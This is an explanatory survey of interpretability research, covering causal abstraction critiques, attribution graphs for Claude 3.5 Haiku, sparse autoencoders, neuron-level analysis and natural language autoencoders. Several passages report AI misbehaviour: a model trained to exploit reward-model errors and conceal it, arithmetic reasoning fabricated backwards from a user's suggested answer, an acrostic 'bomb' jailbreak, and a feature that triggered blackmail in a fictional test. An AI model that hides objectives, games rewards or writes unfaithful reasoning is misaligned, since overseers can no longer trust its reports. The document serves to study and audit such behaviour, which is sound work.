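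Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the proposed test for an illusion also rejects good explanations. The test removes the part of a direction that later weights map to zero and checks whether the remaining part still works. Their example is a network that copies a number x. It has three hidden units with the values x, 0 and x, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The third unit therefore carries the signal, and swapping its value from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. When the swap uses only the part of this direction that affects the output, the result is 1.8, so the test would classify the third unit as an illusion.

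This example is weaker than it looks, because the result depends on the length of the remaining part. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales this part to length 1. They expect rescaling to make the supposed illusion larger, but the output would be exactly 5, so the third unit would pass the test. The misleading direction in this network, which combines the first two units, would also pass, so the rescaled test can't distinguish good directions from bad ones here.

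Their objection to the evidence from GPT-2 is stronger. The disputed directions had an interchange intervention accuracy of 0–4.2%, while the model did the task correctly 91.6% of the time. In the Alpaca work, the team had found accuracies of around 85% even on unfamiliar prompts. They regard 4% as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had reported the low GPT-2 accuracies, but quantified the illusion with a measure based on changes in logits.

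The reply's more fundamental objection is to the word "illusion". It argues that activations naturally vary in directions that don't influence later layers, so these effects are facts about how networks represent information. This position is reasonable for someone who wants to control a model, since they can use a dormant pathway to change the output. But someone who wants to know why the model gave its answer needs to find the pathway that was active without intervention.

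### Many explanations for one small network

Even without dormant pathways, several explanations of a network can pass every test. The Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms in different networks, but Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found many incompatible explanations of the same network. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first is 1 or only the second is.

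The network was small enough to search exhaustively. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on their own, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit in terms of logical operations. They then started with two candidate algorithms and searched the network for matches. Both algorithms matched with 100% interchange intervention accuracy, and together they had 159 perfect alignments.

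Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced these numbers, but only up to about four functions.

XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise the researchers added, which leaves little evidence to distinguish between explanations. Language models process far more varied inputs, but they also have far more components. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the final layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might not arise in language models, but say that anyone who believes this must show why.

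They also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics give the same predictions, so physicists don't have to choose between them. Likewise, several explanations of a network may be equally useful if they all predict its behaviour correctly. The choice matters when they disagree about an untested input, which is when a developer would most want to rely on an explanation.

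### Why unrestricted maps fit anything

DAS can only rotate activations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove, under five assumptions, that if an alignment map can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task is a perfect abstraction of any network that solves that task.

1. The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
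2. Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the steps of the algorithm in order.
5. The network solves the task.

Roughly, this is because an unrestricted map can compute the algorithm itself. Since every input produces distinct activations, the map can identify the input from them, compute any variable in the algorithm and present it as a coordinate. After a swap, it can produce activations that make the network give the predicted answer. For the addition network, such a map could "find" x + y, y + z or any other intermediate value.

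The proof shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn one. They tested Pythia, a family of language models, on the indirect object task, using an algorithm that checks whether the names occur in the order A, B, A or A, B, B. With a flexible non-linear map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% even for models with random weights. The map also aligned the algorithm with the two smallest trained models, which had never learned the task.

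In another experiment, a small network saw two pairs of objects and judged whether both pairs were equal or both unequal. Using rotations, researchers could find the intermediate comparisons, whether the objects in each pair were equal, in the early layers but not in the third. With the flexible map, this difference between layers disappeared. A claim that a network holds a variable in one layer and not in another can therefore depend on which maps the researcher allows.

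### Restrictions that give the claim content

Restricting the map to a linear one prevents it from performing most of the task itself. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, while the most flexible map scored almost perfectly throughout training. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that this pattern makes linear maps look more trustworthy, but they can't justify that intuition formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may also learn part of the task. There is also strong evidence that networks represent some concepts non-linearly, and a linear map would miss those.

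Another option is to prefer simple maps and simple algorithms. As the 410-million-parameter model trained, simpler non-linear maps became enough for a perfect score, so the complexity a map needs does indicate something about the network. But nobody has a principled way to decide how much complexity a gain in accuracy justifies, a problem that researchers who use probes have had for years. Simplicity alone also didn't single out one explanation in the XOR experiments, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra component is a good reason to reject an otherwise successful explanation.

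Testing a map on new kinds of input is more convincing. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. In the price task, the random version of LLaMA also failed this kind of test, while Alpaca passed. This is the main reason to believe the Alpaca result despite the theorem, which guarantees that a perfect map exists but not that a search will find one that works on unfamiliar inputs.

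However, the new inputs must include some on which a wrong algorithm would give a different output from the network. In a puzzle from 2026, a network copies its first input to its output and ignores its second. If researchers test only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1), an algorithm that copies the second input passes every test, including interventions on the intermediate value. But on (1, 0), the algorithm predicts 0 and the network outputs 1.

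One answer is to attach a condition to the explanation, such as "valid when the two inputs are equal". The predictions are then correct, but the explanation still gives the wrong cause, even for inputs that meet the condition. A similar problem could have arisen in the price task if every pair of bounds had been the same distance apart. The midpoint would then always have been a fixed amount above the lower bound, so the tests could not have shown whether the network compared the price with the midpoint or with the lower bound.

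Joshi and colleagues describe the general limit. If the sentiment of a set of texts always changes with their topic, no analysis of those texts can show which of the two a model represents. They recommend that researchers state which alternative explanations their evidence leaves open. For Alpaca, this would mean listing other algorithms that predict the results of the swaps.

Some questions may not require a written algorithm. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks work the same way without specifying how they work. They create variants of each network by altering components that don't affect its behaviour, so each variant should have the same explanation as the original. They then measure how closely the activations of one network match those of another after a linear transformation. If a network is no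 closer to its own variants than to the other network, the two networks probably share an explanation. The score runs from 0, when the networks can always be distinguished, to 1, when they never can.

To check the method, Sun and Toneva wrote six programs that determine whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and built 100 transformers for each. Networks built from the same program had high scores. The four programs that sort the list had an average score of 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with the two that count. On the indirect object task, the average was 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the families. This agrees with earlier studies, which found different circuits in the two families.

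If the method is reliable, researchers could explain a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one. In these tests, Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters appeared to do the indirect object task the same way. But to create the variants, Sun and Toneva had to know which components were outside the circuit, so they relied on circuits that other researchers had already found.

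## Claude 3.5 Haiku: tracing single answers through learned features

Researchers can match a network to a written algorithm only if they have thought of the right algorithm. For most of what a large model does, nobody knows which intermediate steps to look for. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for finding the steps without guessing them first, and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model released in October 2024. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports the findings. The method produces an attribution graph for one output on one prompt, which is a diagram of how the model's internal features influenced one another in producing that output.

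### From neurons to features

Such a diagram is readable only if each unit in it has a clear meaning. Attention heads and whole MLPs do many unrelated jobs. Single neurons are smaller, but they are often polysemantic, responding to several unrelated things. A famous example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models looked even harder to interpret. Cammarata recounts in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) how Anthropic researchers rated the neurons of a small one-layer model in 2023 on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, which meant that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

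The usual explanation is superposition. On this view, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept corresponds to a direction that combines several neurons, and these directions overlap. For example, two neurons can represent three concepts whose directions are 120 degrees apart.

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rabbits | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Texas | −0.50 | 0.87 |
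| Division | −0.50 | −0.87 |

When only one concept is present, measuring along its direction gives 1 and measuring along either of the others gives −0.5. A later layer can discard the −0.5 by setting negative values to zero. If rabbits and Texas occur together, each measures only 0.5, so the arrangement works well as long as few concepts are active at once. But a researcher who studied only neuron 1 would find that it varies with three unrelated subjects.

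A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to separate the concepts again. It rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Training penalizes it for errors in rebuilding the original activation and for using many features at once. Researchers then label each feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

Sparse autoencoders describe the activations at one point in a model, but not how the model computes the next ones. A transcoder has a similar design, except that it reads what goes into an MLP and predicts what comes out, so it can stand in for the MLP. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. In symbols,

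aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗxₗ)

ŷₗ = D₁,ₗa₁ + D₂,ₗa₂ + … + Dₗ,ₗaₗ

where xₗ is the residual stream at layer l, aₗ lists the activations of that layer's features, ŷₗ is the predicted output of the MLP, and E and D are matrices that the transcoder learns. JumpReLU keeps a value that exceeds a threshold and sets any other value to zero. Training reduces the squared difference between ŷₗ and the real MLP output, plus a penalty for each active feature. The penalty levels off as the activation grows, so it comes close to counting how many features are in use.

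The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. Transcoders imitate a model imperfectly. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer test model with the largest transcoder they had trained, the most likely next token stayed the same in about 50% of cases. They chose fairly hard cases, in which the original model was right but less than 80% confident.

### Building the graph

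The imitation is wrong half the time, which would make it unreliable for explaining a particular answer, so the researchers correct it separately for each prompt.

1. Run the original model on the prompt. Record its attention weights and the active features, of which there are roughly a hundred at each position.
2. Add an error node wherever the transcoder's prediction differs from the real MLP output. The node supplies exactly the missing amount.
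3. Fix the attention weights, and the factors by which the model rescales its activations, at their recorded values.
4. Calculate how much each feature, error node and input token contributes to each later feature and to the output.
5. Remove the nodes and connections with little influence on the output.
6. Label the remaining features and group those with related meanings and similar roles.
7. Test the resulting explanation by changing the features in the original model.

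After the third step, the corrected imitation gives exactly the same output as the model on this prompt. This is true by construction, so it isn't evidence that the two compute the output in the same way.

The contribution in the fourth step, called the edge weight, is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of the source feature s, and w(s→t) is the combined strength of all the direct routes from s to the target t, including routes through the fixed attention heads. Because attention is fixed and features have replaced the MLPs, these contributions simply add up. Here is an invented example for a feature that promotes the word "Austin".

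| Source | Activation | Connection strength | Edge weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | 5 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| "Say a capital" | 4 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| "Dallas" | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Error node | – | – | −0.4 |
| Total | | | 4.5 |

If the total exceeds the feature's threshold, its activation is 4.5. The graph implies that removing "Texas" would lower the activation to 1.5, if nothing else changed. An error node has measurable influence but no label or inputs, so any path traced back to one ends there.

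Even for a short prompt, a full graph can have millions of connections. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections remain. In the sixth step, people produce the simple diagrams in the published case studies by deciding which features belong together. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results.

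An intervention's effects can match the graph without confirming it. Lindsey and colleagues hold the changed activations in place up to a chosen layer, so effects before that layer match automatically. Later effects can disagree with the graph, and the researchers give the most weight to changes in the model's output.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this by working out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalling the capital of Texas, or by using a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. The graph contained both routes. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin", and "Dallas" features also promoted "Austin" directly.

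Lindsey and colleagues tested the two-step route by inhibiting each group of features, setting them to a negative multiple of their normal activation. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but had little effect on those for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited the features for naming a capital, the model continued with something other than a capital.

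A more specific test replaced the state. The researchers ran the same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" to identify the "California" features, then returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones. The model answered "Sacramento", as the two-step explanation predicts, which makes this much better evidence than a change to an arbitrary wrong answer. The test resembles an interchange intervention. Similar swaps with places that are not US states sometimes required activating the new features more strongly, so those features may fit this mechanism less well.

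The experiment shows that the intermediate step can determine the answer on this prompt, but not how much of the normal answer depends on that step and how much on the direct link. The researchers describe their cases as existence proofs, meaning that the cases show a mechanism operating in a certain context but can't guarantee that it operates elsewhere.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

Lindsey and colleagues studied a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it" and whose second line, written by the model, is "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for the last word led back to the line break before the second line, where features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. Because language models produce one token at a time, the researchers had expected the model to look for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

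When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature at the line break, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted a "green" feature taken from another poem, the line ended in "green". The same intervention at other tokens did not change the last word. In a random sample of 25 poems, inserting "rabbit" or "green" produced a line ending in that word in 70% of cases.

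The early features also influenced the words in between. In the graph for "like", the "rabbit" features promoted features for making comparisons, and suppressing them changed this word to one that suited "habit". Lindsey and colleagues call this planning because the model represents more than one possible ending, and the preferred one affects the words that lead up to it. The planning is modest, covering a single line, and the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked the right features.

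### When the model's account differs from the trace

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered that 36 + 59 is 95. When asked how it got this, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. The graph showed two parallel routes instead. One combined "something near 36" with "something near 60" to estimate a sum near 92. The other used a memorised fact, that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Combining the two results gave 95.

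The explanation is a false account of this calculation, but that doesn't mean it was deliberate deception. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to do arithmetic through a separate process that gave it no description of the method it had learned.

The same arithmetic features were also active in texts that are not obviously about addition. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the feature for "6 plus 9" helped the model predict the year, 1995. The journal was founded in 1960, so adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998. A mechanism found on one prompt explained an answer on a very different one, which is stronger evidence that the mechanism is general than many similar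 sums would be.

Written reasoning can also differ from the computation in ways that matter more. Lindsey and colleagues compared three cases.

| Problem | What the model wrote | What the graph indicated |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of 0.64 | A calculation using the square root of 64 | The model computed that square root |
| Cosine of 23,423 | That it had used a calculator, which it didn't have | A guess, with no visible calculation |
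| Cosine of 23,423, with a user's suggested final answer of 4 | A calculation that led to 4 | The model worked backwards from 4 |

In the third case, the model had to multiply the cosine by 5 to get the final answer. The graph contained features that combined the suggested answer, 4, with the 5 to give 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8, which the model reported as the cosine. Inhibiting these features made an answer beginning with 8 less likely. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model changed its written calculation to reach the new one. In the square-root problem, a misleading suggestion did not change the final answer.

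Experiments with hints had already shown that a suggestion can influence an answer without appearing in the chain of thought. The graph also shows how the suggestion influenced this answer. The model used it to invent an intermediate result. The evidence for the second case is weaker because it relies on a calculation being missing from a graph that is itself incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues also had a clear idea of what they might find in these examples, so they don't test whether an auditor would notice such reasoning without knowing what to look for.

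### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those cases the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. When the method works, an experienced user can often spot the main mechanism in under ten minutes and understand the overall picture within an hour or two, although testing takes longer.

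The biggest known gap is in explaining attention. Because the attention weights are fixed, a graph can include the information a head moved from one word to another, but not why the head attended to the first word. So when the model worked backwards from a suggested answer in its calculation, the graph doesn't explain why it used that answer at all.

One jailbreak shows how this gap can mislead. The prompt hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of other words, and the model began to comply but refused at the start of its second sentence. Features for the start of a new sentence appeared to promote the refusal. When the researchers set these features to zero and kept attention fixed, the model still refused, but more directly. When they let attention respond to the change, the model kept complying. The features' main effect was therefore through attention, and the graph could not represent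 it.

The same example also showed that a graph can't explain why something failed to happen, such as a refusal in the first sentence, because it includes only active features. The researchers had to compare graphs from several prompts. They guessed that the model had recognised the word but had not connected it with a request for instructions. An experiment supports this guess: activating a feature for that combination, at ten times the strength it later reached, could make the model refuse at once.

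Some paths in a graph may not exist in the model. Suppose one MLP detects a city and a later MLP uses this signal to identify the state. A cross-layer feature can write to both layers, so the transcoder could reproduce both outputs with a single "city" feature. The graph would lack the real intermediate step. The penalty on active features encourages such shortcuts, because one active feature incurs a smaller penalty than two. Ameisen and colleagues found that the effects of interventions generally matched the direction their graphs predicted, with some deviations.

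*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the graphs to explain attention patterns. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues brought together researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode to replicate and extend the original work, so the method no longer depends on one company's tools. Lindsey and colleagues warned in 2025 that finding nothing suspicious in a safety audit should only very modestly reduce concern that a model is dangerous, because the method could easily have missed the problem.

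### Do features describe the model?

Even a complete graph would depend on the quality of its features. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) compare interpretability to a 2009 experiment that showed a dead salmon photographs of people in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it did not correct for the large number of comparisons. Méloux and colleagues cite similar results for sparse autoencoders. In 2025, Heap and colleagues trained them on transformers with random weights and obtained features that looked about as interpretable as those from trained models.

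A likely reason is that text itself has structure. A random network still turns different words into different activations, so a feature can pick out texts about rabbits even though the network has learned nothing about them. A convincing label is therefore weak evidence about what a model has learned. Experiments like the Sacramento swap are less open to this objection, because a random network doesn't produce a correct capital for an intervention to change to another.

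In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that ordinary probes were better than sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, especially on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. The team then made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Detection may require only a correlation, so this result leaves open whether features are useful for discovering a mechanism that nobody has thought of.

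Features that seem to mean the same thing can also have different effects. A May note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that both respond to the word "green" and promote similar tokens. Inhibiting the second feature made the model answer "Red" when asked for the colour of grass, but inhibiting the first did not change that answer. The first feeds later features for writing colours as codes, and inhibiting it changed the model's answer about the code for green from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

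The researchers tested whether such connections help predict a feature's effects. They made ten groups of three to five similar features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt, and they asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features from most to least likely to be that one. A score of 0 means the right feature always came first, and random ranking would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average rank |
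|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| The same, plus the tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Activating texts, plus the later features it influences | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With only the activating texts, the usual basis for labels, the ranking was barely better than chance. Connections helped, but the predictions were still poor. The sample is also small, and Anthropic presents the note as preliminary. In a related test on Claude Haiku 4.5, researchers strengthened several features concerning desperation, and only one led the model to commit blackmail in a fictional scenario. That feature's connections suggested acting on desperation, while the other features seemed to concern talking about it.

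Anthropic still uses sparse autoencoders to study worrying behaviour. The June edition of *Circuits Updates* calls them valuable but unwieldy, because even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or wording. One remedy is to average the activations over a whole turn before looking for features. A model acting as judge preferred the resulting descriptions 77% of the time, but they were less useful for identifying which turn they came from, with 74% accuracy against 95%.

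### The case for returning to neurons

Some researchers now doubt that neurons needed replacing. Cammarata, who works at the AI company Goodfire and helped to establish the earlier view, argued in October 2026 that the field had misread its best-known evidence. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises coverage in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now thinks the neuron for cats and cars detects a V shape that both share. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements in network design but the same size and training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99–100% in the improved version.

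Cammarata's preliminary estimate for language models covers Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, since they can have different roles. About 90% of these halves have one main role, around 7% have two related roles, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Many apparently unrelated responses may have developed from one another during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one role and on how many weak activations a researcher includes.

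Other researchers are unconvinced. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the internals of leading models. Hilton's estimate could be correct even if most neurons have a clear role, because someone could know what each neuron does without knowing how billions of connections produce a particular answer.

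A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), provides more systematic evidence from a Qwen mixture-of-experts model, in which only some groups of neurons, called experts, run on each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero increased the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron they studied, and another model used the descriptions to predict the neurons' behaviour.

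It could tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random text rarely resembles the right passages. In a harder test, replacing a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description repaired 73% of the damage caused by removing the neuron. The descriptions therefore capture most of what a neuron contributes when it is strongly active, but provide less information about its weaker activations.

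Shone and Dunlap reached a similar conclusion. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds both to texts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to texts about the Gospels, the fourth of which is attributed to John. In both cases it promotes "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model.

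The number of neurons may be a bigger obstacle than their individual meanings. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to limit the increase in loss to 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% between the smallest and largest models, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The companion study's result also looks weaker when one counts the expert that runs on every token, which Tigges and colleagues had left untouched. The share of active neurons its model needs then rises from 7.8% to about 12%.

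A transcoder describes each token with roughly a hundred features, but it only approximates part of the model, and nobody can interpret its errors. Neurons are part of the model, so they need no approximation, but there are far more of them to follow. Researchers don't need every neuron to explain one answer, and Ameisen and colleagues note that attribution graphs can use neurons instead of transcoder features. Using neurons would still leave the other gaps, including attention.

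Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team has also moved away from its long-term aim of decomposing models completely, towards work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. This includes monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't express in words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Some newer tools avoid the choice between features and neurons. For example, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use a natural language autoencoder to turn an activation directly into text.

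## A model trained with a hidden objective: can auditors find the cause?

Interventions supported the published explanations based on Claude 3.5 Haiku's attribution graphs, but the researchers could not measure how often a convincing explanation was wrong, because they didn't know the true causes in advance. One way to solve this problem is to train a known cause into a model and ask people who haven't been told the cause to find it. Researchers call this an auditing game, and they call the trained model a model organism, by analogy with the flies and mice that biologists study.

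In March 2025, Marks and colleagues described a game in which four teams investigated a language model with a hidden objective. The teams had to explain a lasting disposition that affected many kinds of answer, which is a much broader task than explaining one token on one prompt.

### Planting the objective

The hidden objective was to exploit errors in reward models, the networks that developers use to score a model's answers during training. Reward models learn people's preferences imperfectly, so a model can sometimes earn a high score with an answer that people wouldn't want. Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue this objective. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later used the same model, describe two stages of training.

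1. The model's pretraining text included synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford study. The study listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate and an aversion to recommending a visit to the doctor.
2. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

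The other five preferences help show whether a model has learned an objective or just a list of habits. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B and a similar split. Their model also exploited the preferences it had only read about, which trained habits would not explain.

Even in this game, the researchers know only what they trained the model to do, not which components carry out the objective. An auditor wins by naming the motivation, and the researchers can check explanations only at that level.

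### Features or a search of the training data?

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. The teams' tools included sparse autoencoders, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified the objective by inspecting active features.

It is hard to say how much the features contributed, because searching the training data also worked. The synthetic documents spell out the preferences, so an auditor can find them by searching for "reward model". In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can play the same game many times without remembering the answer. They found that interpretability tools and semantic search, which finds passages by meaning, were both key to winning.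 A single agent won 13% of the time. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised this to 42%.

The agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data left out the synthetic documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspect that sparse autoencoders may work here as a complicated way to search the training data. Developers have their own training data, so this is a legitimate way for them to find a hidden objective. But the method requires a document that states the objective, and there may be no such document if the model picked up the objective from millions of scored answers.

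The Llama replication provides some evidence that features can help without this advantage. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues used an autoencoder that hadn't been trained on the synthetic documents. One of the 20 features most active at the start of the assistant's turn responded when the model added needless decimal places, recommended films or encouraged people to vote, each of which exploits a different preference. It also responded to documents about the Oxford study. This suggests a shared internal cause, but in the original Llama model the feature responds mainly to chemistry and other technical text. The researchers don't know whether it would have led an auditor to the objective.

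### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in ordinary text. Nobody can label activations with their true meanings, so the test of a description is whether a second model can rebuild the activation from it. The model that writes the description and the model that rebuilds the activation both start as copies of the model under study.

- **The verbalizer** receives a prompt that asks for a description and contains a placeholder token. The researchers replace the placeholder's vector with the activation h, multiplied by a constant, and the verbalizer writes a text z.
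- **The reconstructor** keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from. It reads z and produces a reconstructed activation, AR(z).

Training reduces the loss

L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

where ‖h − AR(z)‖ is the distance between the original activation and its reconstruction, and E is the average over many activations and the texts that the verbalizer writes about them. Training has three parts, and the second and third run together on each batch of activations.

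1. **Warm start.** At first the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation from a later layer in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 to summarise what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of many snippets of text. They trained the verbalizer to produce each summary from the activation at the snippet's last token, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary.
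2. **Reconstructor.** The verbalizer describes new activations, and ordinary gradient training moves each AR(z) closer to h.
3. **Verbalizer.** The loss depends on the verbalizer only through the text it happens to write, so the researchers use reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller error. If three descriptions of one activation lead to errors of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40, training makes the first more likely and the third less likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the warm start helps to keep the text readable.

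The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing this average, and 1 means it is perfect. For example, if activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.80 from h̄ and the loss is 0.24, the score is 1 − 0.24/0.80 = 0.7. Scores were typically 0.3–0.4 after the warm start and reached 0.6–0.8 in the finished autoencoders, whose descriptions therefore leave out 20–40% of the variance.

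A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the words mean what they appear to mean, because the two parts could develop a private code. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the score rose. To check the finished autoencoders, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shuffled the points in each description, paraphrased them or translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. The researchers also accept that the summaries used in the warm start introduce unknown biases, because they are one model's guesses about what another is processing.

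### From "rabbit" to "mouse"

Because the reconstructor turns text into activations, researchers can edit a description and test the effect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of the couplet that ends in "rabbit". The description at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then calculated

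Δ = AR(edited text) − AR(original text)

h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength of the change. Taking the difference cancels much of what the two reconstructions have in common, including shared errors. With a large enough α, "mouse" and "house" replaced "rabbit" as the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6.

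The edit contained the word "mouse", so it might have promoted that word without changing any plan. A second experiment avoids this objection. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers edited the descriptions at one token of the formula to refer to a penalty instead of a reward. Steering with the difference produced more odd numbers than steering with a random direction, although the edit contained no instruction to choose an odd number. This is better evidence that the description captured something the model used. However, the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public interface.

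### Russian replies to English prompts

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, even before the word "vodka" in the prompt. The model still replied in Russian when the prompt had "champagne" in place of "vodka". In five such conversations, each with a different reply language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language of the coming reply and rarely mentioned any other foreign language.

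Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that the behaviour came from faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. A model trained on these would learn to look for small signs of a user's "real" language. The researchers searched the training data and found examples that matched. This is useful to a developer, who can fix the data. The match supports the hypothesis, but a stronger test would be to train the model without those examples and see whether the behaviour disappears.

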